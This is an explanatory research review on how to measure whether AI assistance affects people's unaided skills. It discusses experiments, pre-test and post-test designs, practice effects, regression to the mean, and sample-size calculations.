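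Hidden AI use can ruin an unaided test. It may explain why only unsupervised scores rose on the adaptive-learning platform that Fan cites. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens to confirm that they followed the rules. When the comparison group secretly uses AI during practice, the two groups become more alike, so any real effect looks smaller. Secret use during the test makes whichever group cheats more look more able.

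Contractor and Reyes had two proctors in each room and still found more cheating in the AI group. On the first test, 4.9% of the comparison group broke the rules, and the rate in the AI group was 12.6 percentage points higher. Cheaters scored 17.4 points more than other students. If cheating caused all of that difference, it would account for 0.126 × 17.4, or about 2.2 of the AI group's 6.7 extra points. Lira and colleagues tested people online and blocked pasting, but participants could still copy text from a phone. Excluding the 2.9% who admitted to using outside help did not change the conclusions. Barcaui supervised the test but not the two weeks of preparation, so some of his comparison group may have used AI. If they did, the true loss could be larger than 11 points.

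### Why the results point in opposite directions

| Experiment | Work done with or without AI | Time spent, AI group and comparison group | Unaided test | Effect of AI (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Two programs with a new library | No clear difference | Quiz, at once | −0.74 |
| Barcaui | Preparing a talk | 3.2 and 5.8 hours | Multiple choice, after 45 days | −0.68 |
| Lira and colleagues | Rewriting a cover letter | 3.7 and 4.2 minutes | Rewriting another letter, at once and a day later | +0.38, +0.41 |
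| Contractor and Reyes | Learning a topic and writing an essay | About 33 minutes each | Multiple choice, at once and a week later | +0.27, +0.27 |

A delay before testing can't alone explain the split, because immediate tests produced one loss and two gains, and the advantage lasted in both experiments that tested people twice. The type of question can't alone explain it either, since Barcaui used multiple choice and so did Contractor and Reyes. The AI could produce finished work on request in all four experiments, so that doesn't explain the difference.

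Study time probably explains part of Barcaui's result. His ChatGPT group spent 45% less time preparing, and adjusting for hours studied shrank the gap from 11 points to 6.5. The adjustment is imperfect, because ChatGPT presumably led students to study less. Both groups studied equally long in Contractor and Reyes' laboratory, where students had little else to do with any time they saved. The researchers warn that total learning could still fall in ordinary coursework, where students can spend that time elsewhere. Time doesn't explain the developers' loss, since the two groups took about equally long, or the letter writers' gain, since the AI group practised slightly less.

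The comparison groups also differed in what they had to learn from. People who rewrote a cover letter alone had no model to follow, and a day later they did no better than people who hadn't practised. Developers without AI had error messages, which told them each time they got something wrong. The cover-letter experiment therefore compared AI with a much less effective way of learning than the coding experiment did.

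How people use the AI may matter most, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Among Shen and Tamkin's AI users, those who asked for explanations or put only conceptual questions to the assistant averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged under 40%. In Contractor and Reyes' trial, students who had AI draft their text wrote first essays 0.54 standard deviations better than the comparison group's, but their advantage was only 0.02 a week later. People in both studies chose how to use the tool, and more capable or more curious people may have chosen to ask for explanations. Fan notes that researchers have randomly assigned different forms of help, such as hints or full answers, but no trial in her survey assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves.

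In another of Lira and colleagues' experiments, one group only looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten, with no chance to edit it. On the unaided test, this group did as well as people who had practised with the tool, and better than people who had practised alone (d = 0.37). So people can do less of the work without learning less, at least when one good example shows most of what the test requires. This may not apply to programming or algebra, because a finished program or a solved equation often doesn't show how its author arrived at it.

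One explanation that fits all four results is that AI helps people when it shows them something useful they wouldn't otherwise have seen, and harms them when it takes over the part of the work that would have prepared them for the test. However, this explanation came after the results, and the four experiments cannot confirm it because they differ in task, tool, study time, payment, delay and test. An experiment that kept the task fixed and randomly varied both access to AI and study time could at least separate the effects of those two factors. Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, none of them among the other three discussed here. The average effect on unaided tests was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but individual results ranged from clear losses to large gains.

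### Good scores with AI and worse scores alone

These experiments compare group averages, which don't show whether the people who do best with AI are also the most able without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examined this with Othello, a board game won by the player with more discs at the end. In the main comparison, 111 people, none of them skilled players, finished a game from a set position and could consult GPT-5.5, which had the best move for each turn and would give it on request. They then played two similar positions alone. Another 100 people played all three positions without AI.

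In the first game, people with the assistant ended with 27.3 of the 64 discs on average, against 21.5 for people without it. In the two later games, the groups differed by only 0.25 discs, which could easily be chance. But within the AI group, people who scored higher with the assistant tended to score lower without it (Spearman's rank correlation ρ = −0.31, where +1 means two rankings match exactly and −1 means one is the reverse of the other). Li and colleagues also sorted 97 of these players by whether they did well or badly in each part. Of the 29 who did well with the assistant, 11 (38%) also did well alone, compared with 45 (66%) of the 68 who did badly with it.

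The conversations suggest why. Players who often asked for the next move tended to score higher in the assisted game and lower afterwards, while those who often explained their own reasoning to the assistant did no better in the assisted game but tended to do better alone. One player typed "where?!" and then "now?" four times, won the assisted game, and then averaged 24 discs alone, below the median of 28.5. Another asked about general principles, lost the assisted game badly with 19 discs, and averaged 36 alone.

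The negative correlation means that an employer who hired the top scorers from the assisted game would have ended up with people who played slightly worse without the assistant. It doesn't mean that the assistant made people worse, since on average the AI group did as well alone as the group that never had it. It also doesn't show that thinking aloud caused better play, because people who reason aloud may learn more from any game.

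### Recording a judgement before the advice appears

Separate tests interrupt people's work. For tasks with a definite answer, researchers can instead use the judge-advisor method, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) does. For each case, the person records an answer and their confidence in it, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The share of first answers that are right measures unaided capability during ordinary use. The share of final answers that are right measures the output, and the difference between the two shares is what the advice added.

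Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans in January and 100 equally difficult ones in June, answering each first on her own and then with AI. Her correct first answers fall from 80 to 74, while her correct final answers rise from 88 to 90. A hospital that kept only the final answers would record an improvement. If it also kept the first answers, it could see that she had become less accurate on her own and that the AI's contribution had doubled from 8 scans to 16.

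Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues that measured people's accuracy before, during and immediately after AI help. AI improved people's judgements while they had it, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve over the four weeks. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using AI fell from week to week. The study had no group without AI, so boredom or harder items could also have caused the fall.

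One weakness of this method is that people who know advice is coming may not put much effort into their first answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a study of how readily people accept advice, contains a possible remedy. Participants made a first choice in each of several financial decisions, and in randomly chosen cases they then saw only the message "No advice available." If people can't predict when this will happen and are rewarded for correct answers, they have a reason to take every first answer seriously.

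Committing to an answer first may also change how people treat the advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that is far from their own first judgement. Committing to an answer also gives people practice. A radiologist who must judge every scan herself may keep skills that a colleague who always sees the AI's reading first would lose, so her results may not apply to him.

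A record of unaided answers is biased unless everyone has to answer every case before seeing the AI's recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an experiment with timed medical decisions in which the recommendation appeared after a delay. In 103 of 306 decisions where the recommendation was correct, participants answered and moved on before seeing it. These unaided answers probably came disproportionately from easy cases and confident people, so they are a poor guide to how the participants would have done alone on the rest.

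### Lost ability, lost willingness and disruption

People can score lower without the tool even if they haven't lost any ability. They may have become less willing to try, and a simple calculation shows how that can look like lost skill:

score = share of questions attempted × share of those answered correctly

A group can score lower just by skipping more questions. If one group attempts 95% of the questions, another attempts 80%, and both get 60% of their attempts right, the first scores 57% and the second 48%. Equal accuracy on attempted questions doesn't prove equal skill, though, because people tend to skip the hardest questions, which raises the accuracy of the group that skips more. Researchers can record skipped questions and time spent, then repeat the test with a reward for each correct answer. If the gap closes, the problem was mainly effort, and more training would not have fixed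 it.

Losing a tool mid-session can also disrupt people's work for a few minutes. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Grace Liu and colleagues addressed this by giving the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions and removing it before the test, so that both groups lost an aid. A few warm-up questions without the tool or a second test on another day would also help. Disruption probably doesn't explain Barcaui's result, because his students had finished their talks weeks before the test.

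Trattner separates the immediate value of having a tool from its lasting effect on the person:

tool-removal cost = average score with the tool now − average score without it now

transfer effect = average later unaided score after practice with AI − average later unaided score after some other activity

To measure how much removing the tool lowers scores, researchers take people who have all practised with AI and randomly decide who has it on which questions. To measure what people learn from practising with AI, they randomly assign the practice itself and test everyone without AI after a delay, such as one to two weeks. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people later score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. Removing the tool lowers the AI group's scores by 20 points. A manager who saw only that drop might conclude that AI had eroded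 their skills, even though they are as able as people who practised without it and more able than people who did not practise.

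## What a before-and-after change contains when there is only one group

A school or employer that tries out an AI tool often has nobody to compare its users with. It tests people, lets them use the tool for a few weeks and then tests them again without it. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of K1 − K0, the change in unaided capability, and it is tempting to credit all of it to the tool. But scores change for other reasons too. The observed change is a sum:

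observed change = tool's effect + practice + regression to the mean + fatigue or boredom + outside events + differences between the tests

The tool's effect is the gap between people's later scores and the scores they would have had after spending the same period without the tool. When everyone has the tool, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The other terms can push the result in either direction:

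| Term | Where it comes from | Effect on the second score |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Having done the test or task before | Usually up |
| Regression to the mean | Choosing people because their first scores were extreme | Up for low scorers, down for high scorers |
| Fatigue or boredom | Long sessions, repetitive tasks | Usually down |
| Outside events | Anything else that happens between the tests | Up or down |
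| Differences between the tests | Easier or harder questions, different marking or pay | Up or down |

None of these terms shrinks as more people take part, so a one-group study of 10,000 people can be as misleading as one of 50. For this reason, Campbell and Stanley (1963) introduced the one-group design as a "bad example" in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a classic guide to what can go wrong in experiments.

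### A gain of 1.32 and a shortfall of 0.63

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how large the other terms can be. The analysis covered 124 American adults with university degrees, who solved logic puzzles online for about an hour. Each puzzle gave five clues to the correct order of six objects. People had two attempts and then saw the solution.

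Everyone worked without AI for about eight minutes at the start and again at the end. For the 20 minutes in between, the researchers randomly assigned people to no AI, costly AI or cheap AI. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help deducted 0.18 points in the costly group and 0.1 in the cheap group. The "AI" was a simulation that answered each request with the position of one randomly chosen object, and the position was always correct.

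Wu and colleagues scored people on correct placements per minute, dividing the average number of objects they placed correctly by the average time they took. Of the 75 people who never asked for AI, 42 had no access to it and 33 had access but didn't use it. Their score rose 90%, from 2.03 to 3.86, and none of that improvement can have come from AI help.

| Assigned group | People | Gain from first to last phase (correct placements per minute) |
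|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | 1.95 |
| Costly AI | 39 | 1.66 |
| Cheap AI | 43 | 1.32 |

A study of the cheap-AI group alone would have reported a gain of 1.32, and its readers might well have concluded that AI help makes people better at logic puzzles. The group without AI gives the opposite impression:

estimated effect of cheap AI = 1.32 − 1.95 = −0.63

People with cheap AI got better, but they improved by about a third less than people without it.

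The evidence for the shortfall is weak. Wu and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a smaller gain with AI, and got p < 0.10. If cheap AI made no difference, chance would still produce a shortfall this large in almost one experiment in ten. Their figures imply that cheap AI could have made the gain anywhere from 1.6 smaller to 0.3 larger. The evidence that people improved with practice is much stronger. Among people who never asked for AI, the same kind of calculation puts the true rise between about 1.3 and 2.3.

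In the last phase, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, but people who had been offered cheap AI were slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who had no AI. One possible reason is that they had practised less on their own.

Other parts of the set-up probably raised everyone's final scores. Some objects carried visual markers that hinted at their positions, so people could learn a shortcut that would be useless on other puzzles. Pay also rose from 15 cents a point in the first two phases to 18 cents in the last, which gave people a reason to try harder. With only one group, any gains from the markers and the higher pay would have looked like part of the tool's effect. Here both applied to all three groups, so they can't easily explain why one group gained less than another.

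Wu and colleagues suspect that AI does harm when it replaces people's own reasoning. They calculated the share of time each person spent on each puzzle before first asking for help. People with a higher share improved more, while the number of requests had no detectable link with improvement. But people chose when to ask, and the link between that share and improvement was no longer clearly different from zero once the researchers also accounted for the assigned group.

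### How large practice effects are

The best estimates of practice effects come from tests of general mental ability, which many job applicants and students take more than once. In *Retesting in selection*, Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007) pooled 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of first-time scores to about the 60th. Gains were larger when people also received coaching and when both tests had the same questions.

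An average gain of 0.26 is about as large as the advantage Contractor and Reyes found for students allowed to use AI, so a one-group study that reported such a gain might have measured only practice. In Fan, Tang and colleagues' essay experiment, students with no extra help gained as much on the knowledge test as those who revised with ChatGPT.

Subtracting 0.26 from any observed gain won't solve this, because practice effects vary too much. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) gives averages from four meta-analyses, which range from 0.23 to 0.42. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) tested 203 people three times and found that scores rose by about two-thirds of a standard deviation each time, or about 10 IQ points. The rise was largest for memory and smallest for creativity.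 If a firm saw a gain of 0.50 after introducing an AI tool, subtracting 0.26 would leave a benefit of 0.24, but subtracting 0.67 would leave a loss of 0.17.

Scores that depend on speed need particular care. Scharfen, Blum and Holling's meta-analysis found that people answered faster each time they repeated a test of mental speed, and that they sped up more on complex tasks than on simple ones. The gains did not level off over four sittings. Logic puzzles are complex, and Wu and colleagues' score rises when people work faster, so a large practice effect is unsurprising.

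Whether a practice effect counts as a false gain depends on its cause. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests*, describe three possibilities. People may have improved at what the test measures. They may be less anxious and more used to the format, in which case the second score is probably more accurate. Or they may have learned tricks or remembered items that help only on this test. Someone who gets better at algebra by doing algebra has learned something real, but that improvement isn't evidence that a school's chatbot helped.

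Waiting longer between tests reduces the practice effect, but Scharfen, Jansen and Holling cite estimates that the effect takes between two and thirteen years to disappear. A more practical remedy is to test people several times before they get the tool. In Scharfen, Peters and Holling's *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (2018), a meta-analysis of 122 studies, scores stopped rising after the third test. If a group's scores have levelled off before the tool arrives, a later rise is less likely to come from practice with the test. The extra tests take time, though, and may themselves teach the skill.

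### Regression to the mean

Every test score is partly luck. A student may have slept badly, guessed well or revised the one topic that came up. People with very low scores have, on average, had worse luck than others, and there is no reason for their bad luck to continue. Their next scores therefore tend to be higher even if they have learned nothing. If the average and spread of scores stay the same from one test to the next, the typical size of this change is

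expected change = (1 − r) × (mean − first score)

Here r is the correlation between the two tests. It is 1 if people's first scores predict their second scores perfectly, and 0 if they predict nothing.

Suppose the average score in a school is 50, the correlation r between the first and second test is 0.7, and the school gives an AI tutor to students who scored 35. Their scores will rise by an expected (1 − 0.7) × (50 − 35) = 4.5 points even if the tutor does nothing. For the same reason, the scores of students who started at 65 will fall by 4.5 points on average. The gap between the two sets of students shrinks from 30 points to 21, which the school may mistake for evidence that AI helps its weakest students most.

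Campbell and Stanley suggest checking for regression to the mean by running the analysis backwards, starting with the students who scored lowest on the second test and looking up their first scores. If luck is responsible, those first scores will also be closer to the average, and the students will seem to have got worse. Comparing the spread of all the scores on each test also helps. If weak students are really catching up and nothing else has changed, the spread should shrink, whereas regression to the mean leaves it the same.

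In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people who started with lower ability improved more. The researchers attributed this to their having more room to improve, but regression to the mean may also have contributed. Their statistical model allows for luck by treating accuracy and speed as two imperfect signs of a person's ability. But someone who was distracted for the first eight minutes would have been both slow and inaccurate, so the model would have underestimated their ability.

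Regression to the mean is a problem when a school picks struggling students, or when staff volunteer for an AI course after a bad month. If a whole class or department takes part, the lucky and unlucky people cancel out. Selecting people by a measure other than the pre-test doesn't fully solve this. If a school chooses students who failed a class exam and gives them a separate pre-test the same week, whatever was troubling them that week may lower both scores, and it may have passed by the post-test three months later.

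Researchers can reduce the effect by using a longer test. Doubling a test's length with equally good questions changes the correlation from r to 2r ÷ (1 + r). In the example, r rises from 0.7 to about 0.82, and the expected rise for a student who scored 35 falls from 4.5 points to about 2.6. Researchers can also choose people by one test, give them a fresh pre-test on another day, and measure change only from the fresh score. Most of the regression will then have happened before the measurement starts.

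### Fatigue and outside events

Fatigue can make people's abilities seem to decline when they haven't. People in the logic-puzzle study typically spent 56 minutes on it, and some were probably tired by the last phase. If so, their scores understate how much they had learned. In a study lasting several weeks, boredom is more likely, especially if people keep doing the same kind of task. Campbell and Stanley group tiredness and boredom with growing older because all three come with the passage of time. With children, growing older can have a larger effect than the other two. A ten-year-old will read better after a school year whether or not the school has bought a reading tutor.

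Outside events can have an effect of any size. In Campbell and Stanley's example, a researcher named Collier measured students' attitudes in a classroom in 1940 while they read Nazi propaganda. France fell to the German army during the study. The students' attitudes changed, but the news was a more likely cause than the reading. In a study of AI, the event might be a training course, a new manager, an approaching exam, or a second AI tool that people start using at home.

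This makes it hard to choose the time between tests, because no interval removes every problem. A gap of an hour leaves little room for outside events, but people will remember the first test and may be tired. After six months they will remember less of the test, but much else will have happened to them.

### Making the two tests comparable

If the second test is easier than the first, scores will rise even if people haven't improved. Using the same test twice avoids this but lets people remember the answers. The usual solution is to write parallel forms, two versions with different questions of equal difficulty. Changing the numbers in each question isn't enough, because small changes can make a problem much harder. Researchers should try both forms on people similar to those in the study and check that the averages and the spread of scores match.

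Two forms of a test rarely match exactly in difficulty, so researchers use counterbalancing. Half the participants, chosen at random, take form A and then form B, and the rest take B and then A. Suppose form B is 6 points easier and people truly improve by 4 points. Those who take A first appear to gain 10 points, and those who take B first appear to lose 2. The average of +10 and −2 is the true gain of 4. Half the difference between them is 6, the amount by which form B is easier.

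Counterbalancing doesn't remove practice effects, since everyone still takes two tests. Parallel forms only reduce them because, as Scharfen and colleagues point out, people can carry a strategy from one version of a test to another. Wu and colleagues designed their puzzles to be equally difficult and shuffled the order within each phase. If the last set was still slightly easier than the first, shuffling within a phase couldn't correct for it, although the easier set would have helped all three groups.

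Even when the two tests have equivalent questions, scores can change because other conditions change. Markers may become more lenient between the tests unless they mark both sets of answers together, in shuffled order. Pay, time limits and supervision should also stay the same. When people rate themselves, the standard they use can change, which researchers call response shift.

Ceiling effects can hide real gains. Someone who gets 18 out of 20 on the pre-test can't gain more than 2 points, however much they learn. Low scorers have more room to rise, so a ceiling can also make a tool seem to help only them. If people start with about half the marks, the test leaves room for both gains and losses.

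Measuring speed is another way to avoid a ceiling on scores. In the logic-puzzle study, someone who already placed all six objects correctly could still raise their score by working faster. But scoring correct placements per minute can reward carelessness. Placing six objects correctly in two minutes gives a score of 3, while placing only four correctly in one minute gives a score of 4. Accuracy and time are therefore worth reporting separately as well, as Wu and colleagues did.

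### When the pre-test changes what the tool does

Adding up the terms assumes the tool would have had the same effect without a pre-test. This may be wrong, because trying a problem before seeing the answer can help people learn from the answer. *Struggle First, Prompt Later* (2025) describes an experiment by Giebl and colleagues in which people who attempted a difficult problem before searching Google remembered more of what they found.

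Akgun and Toker (2024), in *Evaluating the Effect of Pretesting with Conversational AI on Retention*, randomly chose some participants to attempt a pre-test before using ChatGPT on a statistics problem, while the rest used it straight away. Those who took the pre-test did better. So a before-and-after study of ChatGPT, which also begins with a pre-test, may show the benefit of struggling with a problem before asking for help, when most people outside the study will just ask for help.

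A pre-test can also alert people to what matters. Campbell and Stanley imagine an audience that answers a hundred questions about anti-Semitism and then watches *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film about prejudice. The questions might lead some viewers to notice the message when they would otherwise have just enjoyed the love story. Similarly, a pre-test that asks office workers to find mistakes in AI-written reports may make them more suspicious of the AI for weeks.

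The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a way to detect such effects in 1949. His design randomly assigns people to four groups:

| Group | Pre-test | Tool | Post-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No | Yes |

Using the groups' average post-test scores, researchers can then calculate:

effect of the pre-test alone = B − D

tool's effect with a pre-test = A − B

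tool's effect without a pre-test = C − D

change in the tool's effect due to the pre-test = (A − B) − (C − D)

In a Norwegian study by Kvalem and colleagues, a pre-test appeared to make a large difference to the measured effect of training. The researchers trained secondary-school students to teach their peers about sex, and some of the students first filled in an 80-item questionnaire. Six months later, the researchers asked students who had been sexually active before the study whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex. Among those who had filled in the questionnaire, 70% of trained students had used one, compared with 51% of untrained students. Among those who hadn't, the figures were 43% and 52%. Training therefore appeared to raise condom use by 19 percentage points with the questionnaire and to lower it by 9 without it, a difference of about 28 points. However, only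 49 of the students had received training without the questionnaire, and the pattern was no longer statistically clear after a year.

Such large differences seem to be uncommon. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed Kvalem's study and nine others that used Solomon's design outside the laboratory. It found little evidence that pre-tests changed the effects of the programmes, but there were too few good studies to rule it out. More recently, *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults*, a trial with 632 people, found such a change on only one of its many outcomes, which could easily be chance. A pre-test can also make a programme less effective, as Campbell and Stanley report it did for spelling lessons in Solomon's own experiment.

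Studies sometimes use Solomon's name for a weaker check. *Disaster Medicine Training for Medical Students in Lebanon* compared students who had taken a pre-test with students who hadn't, and found similar scores after the course. But all the students received training, so the study had no equivalent of groups B and D. If the pre-test had taught students something and also made the course less useful, the two effects could have cancelled out.

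In the full design, the margin of error for the change due to the pre-test is twice as large as for the tool's average effect, so researchers need four times as many participants to measure that change equally well. Recruiting them is rarely worthwhile in schools, where tests are routine and a study with a pre-test resembles normal teaching. The full design matters more for a workplace tool whose users will never take a test before they start.

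### When a one-group study is still worth running

Some questions don't require knowing what caused the change. A hospital may need to know whether its nurses can calculate doses correctly when the AI system is down. If 30% of them fail an unaided test after a year with the system, the hospital has a problem, whether the AI weakened their skills or they never had them. A single test against a fixed standard is enough to find this out, and a pre-test would only help show how long the problem has existed.

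A one-group study can also show that people learned something, if the change is much larger than the other terms could plausibly produce. Suppose no one in a group of beginners can write a working program in a new language, and after a week with an AI tutor they all can without help. Regression to the mean and familiarity with the test can't explain that change, but the result doesn't show that the tutor was better than a textbook.

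A fall in scores deserves more attention than a rise of the same size, because practice normally pushes scores up. If an unselected group does worse on an equally difficult test after three months with an AI tool, and people were rested and trying hard, the tool may well have done harm. Outside events could still explain the fall, but the result would justify a proper trial before the employer gives the tool to everyone.

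A one-group study is most often useful as a pilot for a randomised trial. Twenty or thirty people are enough to find out whether the instructions make sense, whether the test is too easy to show improvement, and whether anyone can finish it in the time allowed. Their results also give a rough idea of how much scores vary, which researchers need to know to decide how many people the trial should have. Campbell and Stanley thought the one-group design worth using when nothing better was possible. An employer that at first has licences for only half its staff can do better by drawing lots for who gets the tool now and testing everyone before the rest receive it.

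## Adding a randomised comparison group

Suppose an employer draws lots for an AI tool and tests all its staff, without the tool, at the start and end of a three-month trial. Staff who got the tool rise from 50 to 62 on average. Staff who are still waiting for it rise from 50 to 58. Practice with the test, a new manager, an easier second paper and anything else that moved both groups equally is part of both changes, so subtracting removes it:

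change with the tool = tool's effect + shared influences = 12

change without the tool = shared influences = 8

tool's effect = 12 − 8 = 4

The employer doesn't need to know how much of the 8 points came from practice and how much from the easier test paper. Regression to the mean also cancels out, even if the employer tries the tool only on its weakest staff, as long as it selects them first and then randomly assigns them to the two groups.

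Subtracting the comparison group's results from the AI group's doesn't remove influences that affect one group more than the other. Losing the tool just before the test may unsettle the people who had it. They may also cheat more, as the AI group did in Contractor and Reyes' trial, or try harder because they believe the tool has helped them. Researchers can check for the effect of that belief by giving another group a sham AI. Staff still waiting for the tool may borrow a colleague's login, which makes the tool look less effective than it is.

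Some differences between the groups belong in the estimate, depending on the question. Barcaui's students studied for much less time when they had ChatGPT. A university deciding whether to allow ChatGPT would want to count that difference, but a researcher measuring how much students learn from an hour of study with ChatGPT would want to exclude it.

### Three ways to use the pre-test

Researchers can compare the groups' final scores, compare their changes (which economists call difference-in-differences), or compare final scores after adjusting for the pre-test. One formula covers all three:

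estimated effect = difference in final scores − b × difference in pre-test scores

Comparing only final scores sets b to 0, and comparing changes in scores sets it to 1. To adjust for the pre-test, researchers estimate b from the data. If two people in the same group start one point apart, b is how many points apart they typically finish. If scores are equally spread out on both tests, b equals r, the correlation between the two sets of scores.

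Say the AI group happens to start at 54 and finish at 63, while the comparison group starts at 50 and finishes at 60. With r = 0.7, the three estimates are:

- final scores only: 63 − 60 = +3
- changes: 9 − 10 = −1
- adjusted: 3 − 0.7 × 4 = +0.2

Comparing final scores counts the AI group's head start as an effect of the tool. Comparing changes in scores overcorrects, because part of any head start is luck on the day and would have disappeared anyway. The adjusted estimate subtracts only the part that would probably have lasted. Researchers should choose the method before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose here whether to report a positive or a negative effect.

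Over many random draws, all three methods are right on average. They differ in how far chance can push a single result. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is proportional to:

- final scores only: 1
- changes: 2(1 − r)
- adjusted: 1 − r²

A change in score includes chance variation from two tests instead of one, so comparing changes is less precise than comparing final scores alone unless the correlation between pre-test and final scores, r, is above 0.5. Adjusting final scores for the pre-test removes the share of their variation that the pre-test predicts, which is r². In a reasonably large trial, this adjustment is at least as precise as either of the other methods.

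These factors determine how many people a trial needs. The usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² × variance factor

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For an effect of d = 0.2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04, or about 392 people per group, before multiplying by the factor.

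| Correlation between tests (r) | Final scores only | Changes | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 392 | 549 | 357 |
| 0.5 | 392 | 392 | 294 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 235 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 392 | 78 | 75 |

A pre-test that correlates at 0.7 with the final test cuts the number of participants needed by almost half. Most of the trials described so far had far fewer than 200 people per group, so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

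Schools usually assign whole classes to a tool, and then they need more students, because classmates' scores resemble one another. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of students in a class and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, is here the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 30 students in a class and an ICC of 0.1, the factor is 3.9. The 392 students per group become about 1,530, or 51 classes.

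A pre-test can reduce the required sample even more when whole classes or year groups are randomised, because their average scores are quite predictable. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested an AI mathematics tutor in Tennessee by assigning whole year groups at random. Without the pre-test, their estimate for one term was 0.007 standard deviations (standard error 0.057). Adjusting for the pre-test moved the estimate to 0.050 and cut the standard error to 0.023. They would have needed about six times as many year groups to get the same precision without it.

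The choice between comparing changes and adjusting for the first score matters more when people choose their own group. Suppose staff who sign up for an AI tool average 70 on both tests, and staff who don't sign up average 50 on both. Comparing changes gives an effect of 0. Adjusting with b = 0.7 gives 20 − 0.7 × 20 = +6, because a 20-point gap on the first test then predicts only a 14-point gap on the second. This is Lord's paradox, which the psychologist Frederic Lord described in 1967 with an example about students' weight.

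Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without the tool. Comparing changes in scores assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount. Adjusting for pre-test scores assumes that people who started with equal scores would have finished with equal scores, whichever group they chose. We can't tell from the scores which assumption is true. Assigning people to groups at random avoids the paradox, because any pre-test gap is then due to chance and is usually small.

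### A gain in one group and none in the other

A common mistake is to test each group's gain separately instead of testing the difference between them. Suppose the AI group gains 5 points and the comparison group gains 3, each with a standard error of 2. The AI group's gain is statistically significant (p = 0.01) and the comparison group's is not (p = 0.13), but these results don't show that only the AI group improved, or that the AI worked. The difference between the gains is 2 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. If the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large almost half the time.

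People can make the same mistake when comparing two years of one trial. In Tennessee the tutor's effect was 0.020 standard deviations in the first year, which was not significant, and 0.084 in the second, which was. Oreopoulos and Low tested the difference between the years directly and found that it could well be chance (p = 0.61), so these results don't show that the programme started working only in its second year.

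A finding of no difference needs just as much care, because a small study can miss a large effect. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for US graduate schools. The researchers used an equivalence test with a margin of a quarter of a standard deviation in learning gains, checking whether AI tutoring could be worse or better than human tutoring by at least that much. They ruled out both, which is evidence that AI and human tutoring were equivalent within that margin.

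That conclusion depends on the equivalence margin. Gains vary less than scores do when r is above 0.5, so at r = 0.7 a margin of 0.25 standard deviations in gains would be about 0.19 standard deviations in scores. Two tutors could differ by nearly the effect of 0.2 in the table above and still be judged equivalent.

### The fraction experiments

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if researchers analyse everyone they assigned. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues, shows how much can depend on who is left out of the analysis. In its first experiment, published in April 2026, 354 people worked through 12 increasingly difficult fraction problems. The AI group had a sidebar chat assistant, based on GPT-5, that could see each problem and would solve it on request. The comparison group worked alone. Everyone then had three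 more problems without help. The AI group knew that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

On those three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the comparison group solved 73% (d = −0.42). The AI group also skipped 20%, while the comparison group skipped 11%. Many readers took this as evidence that ten minutes with a chatbot makes people worse at arithmetic and quicker to give up.

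But these averages leave out people whose scores on the first 12 problems were too low. Someone who is bad at fractions, or isn't trying, can still score well on those problems by asking the assistant for the answers. Without the assistant, the same person scores badly and is excluded. The rule removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group (3%) and 43 of the 163 in the comparison group (26%). So the researchers compared nearly everyone who had AI with roughly the better three-quarters of those who didn't.

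Grace Liu and colleagues revised the paper in October 2026. The revised comparison group averages 74% instead of 73%, and the effect is −0.45 instead of −0.42, but the unequal exclusions remain. We can work out how much they might matter by supposing that the excluded people would have solved a tenth of the test problems:

comparison group: (120 × 0.74 + 43 × 0.10) ÷ 163 = 0.57

AI group: (185 × 0.57 + 6 × 0.10) ÷ 191 = 0.56

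If the excluded people would have solved a tenth of the problems, the gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to less than 2. If they would have solved half, it would still be 11 points. A tenth seems more plausible to me, because they had just done badly on similar problems, but only their actual test scores could settle it. Without those scores, the experiment is weak evidence of harm.

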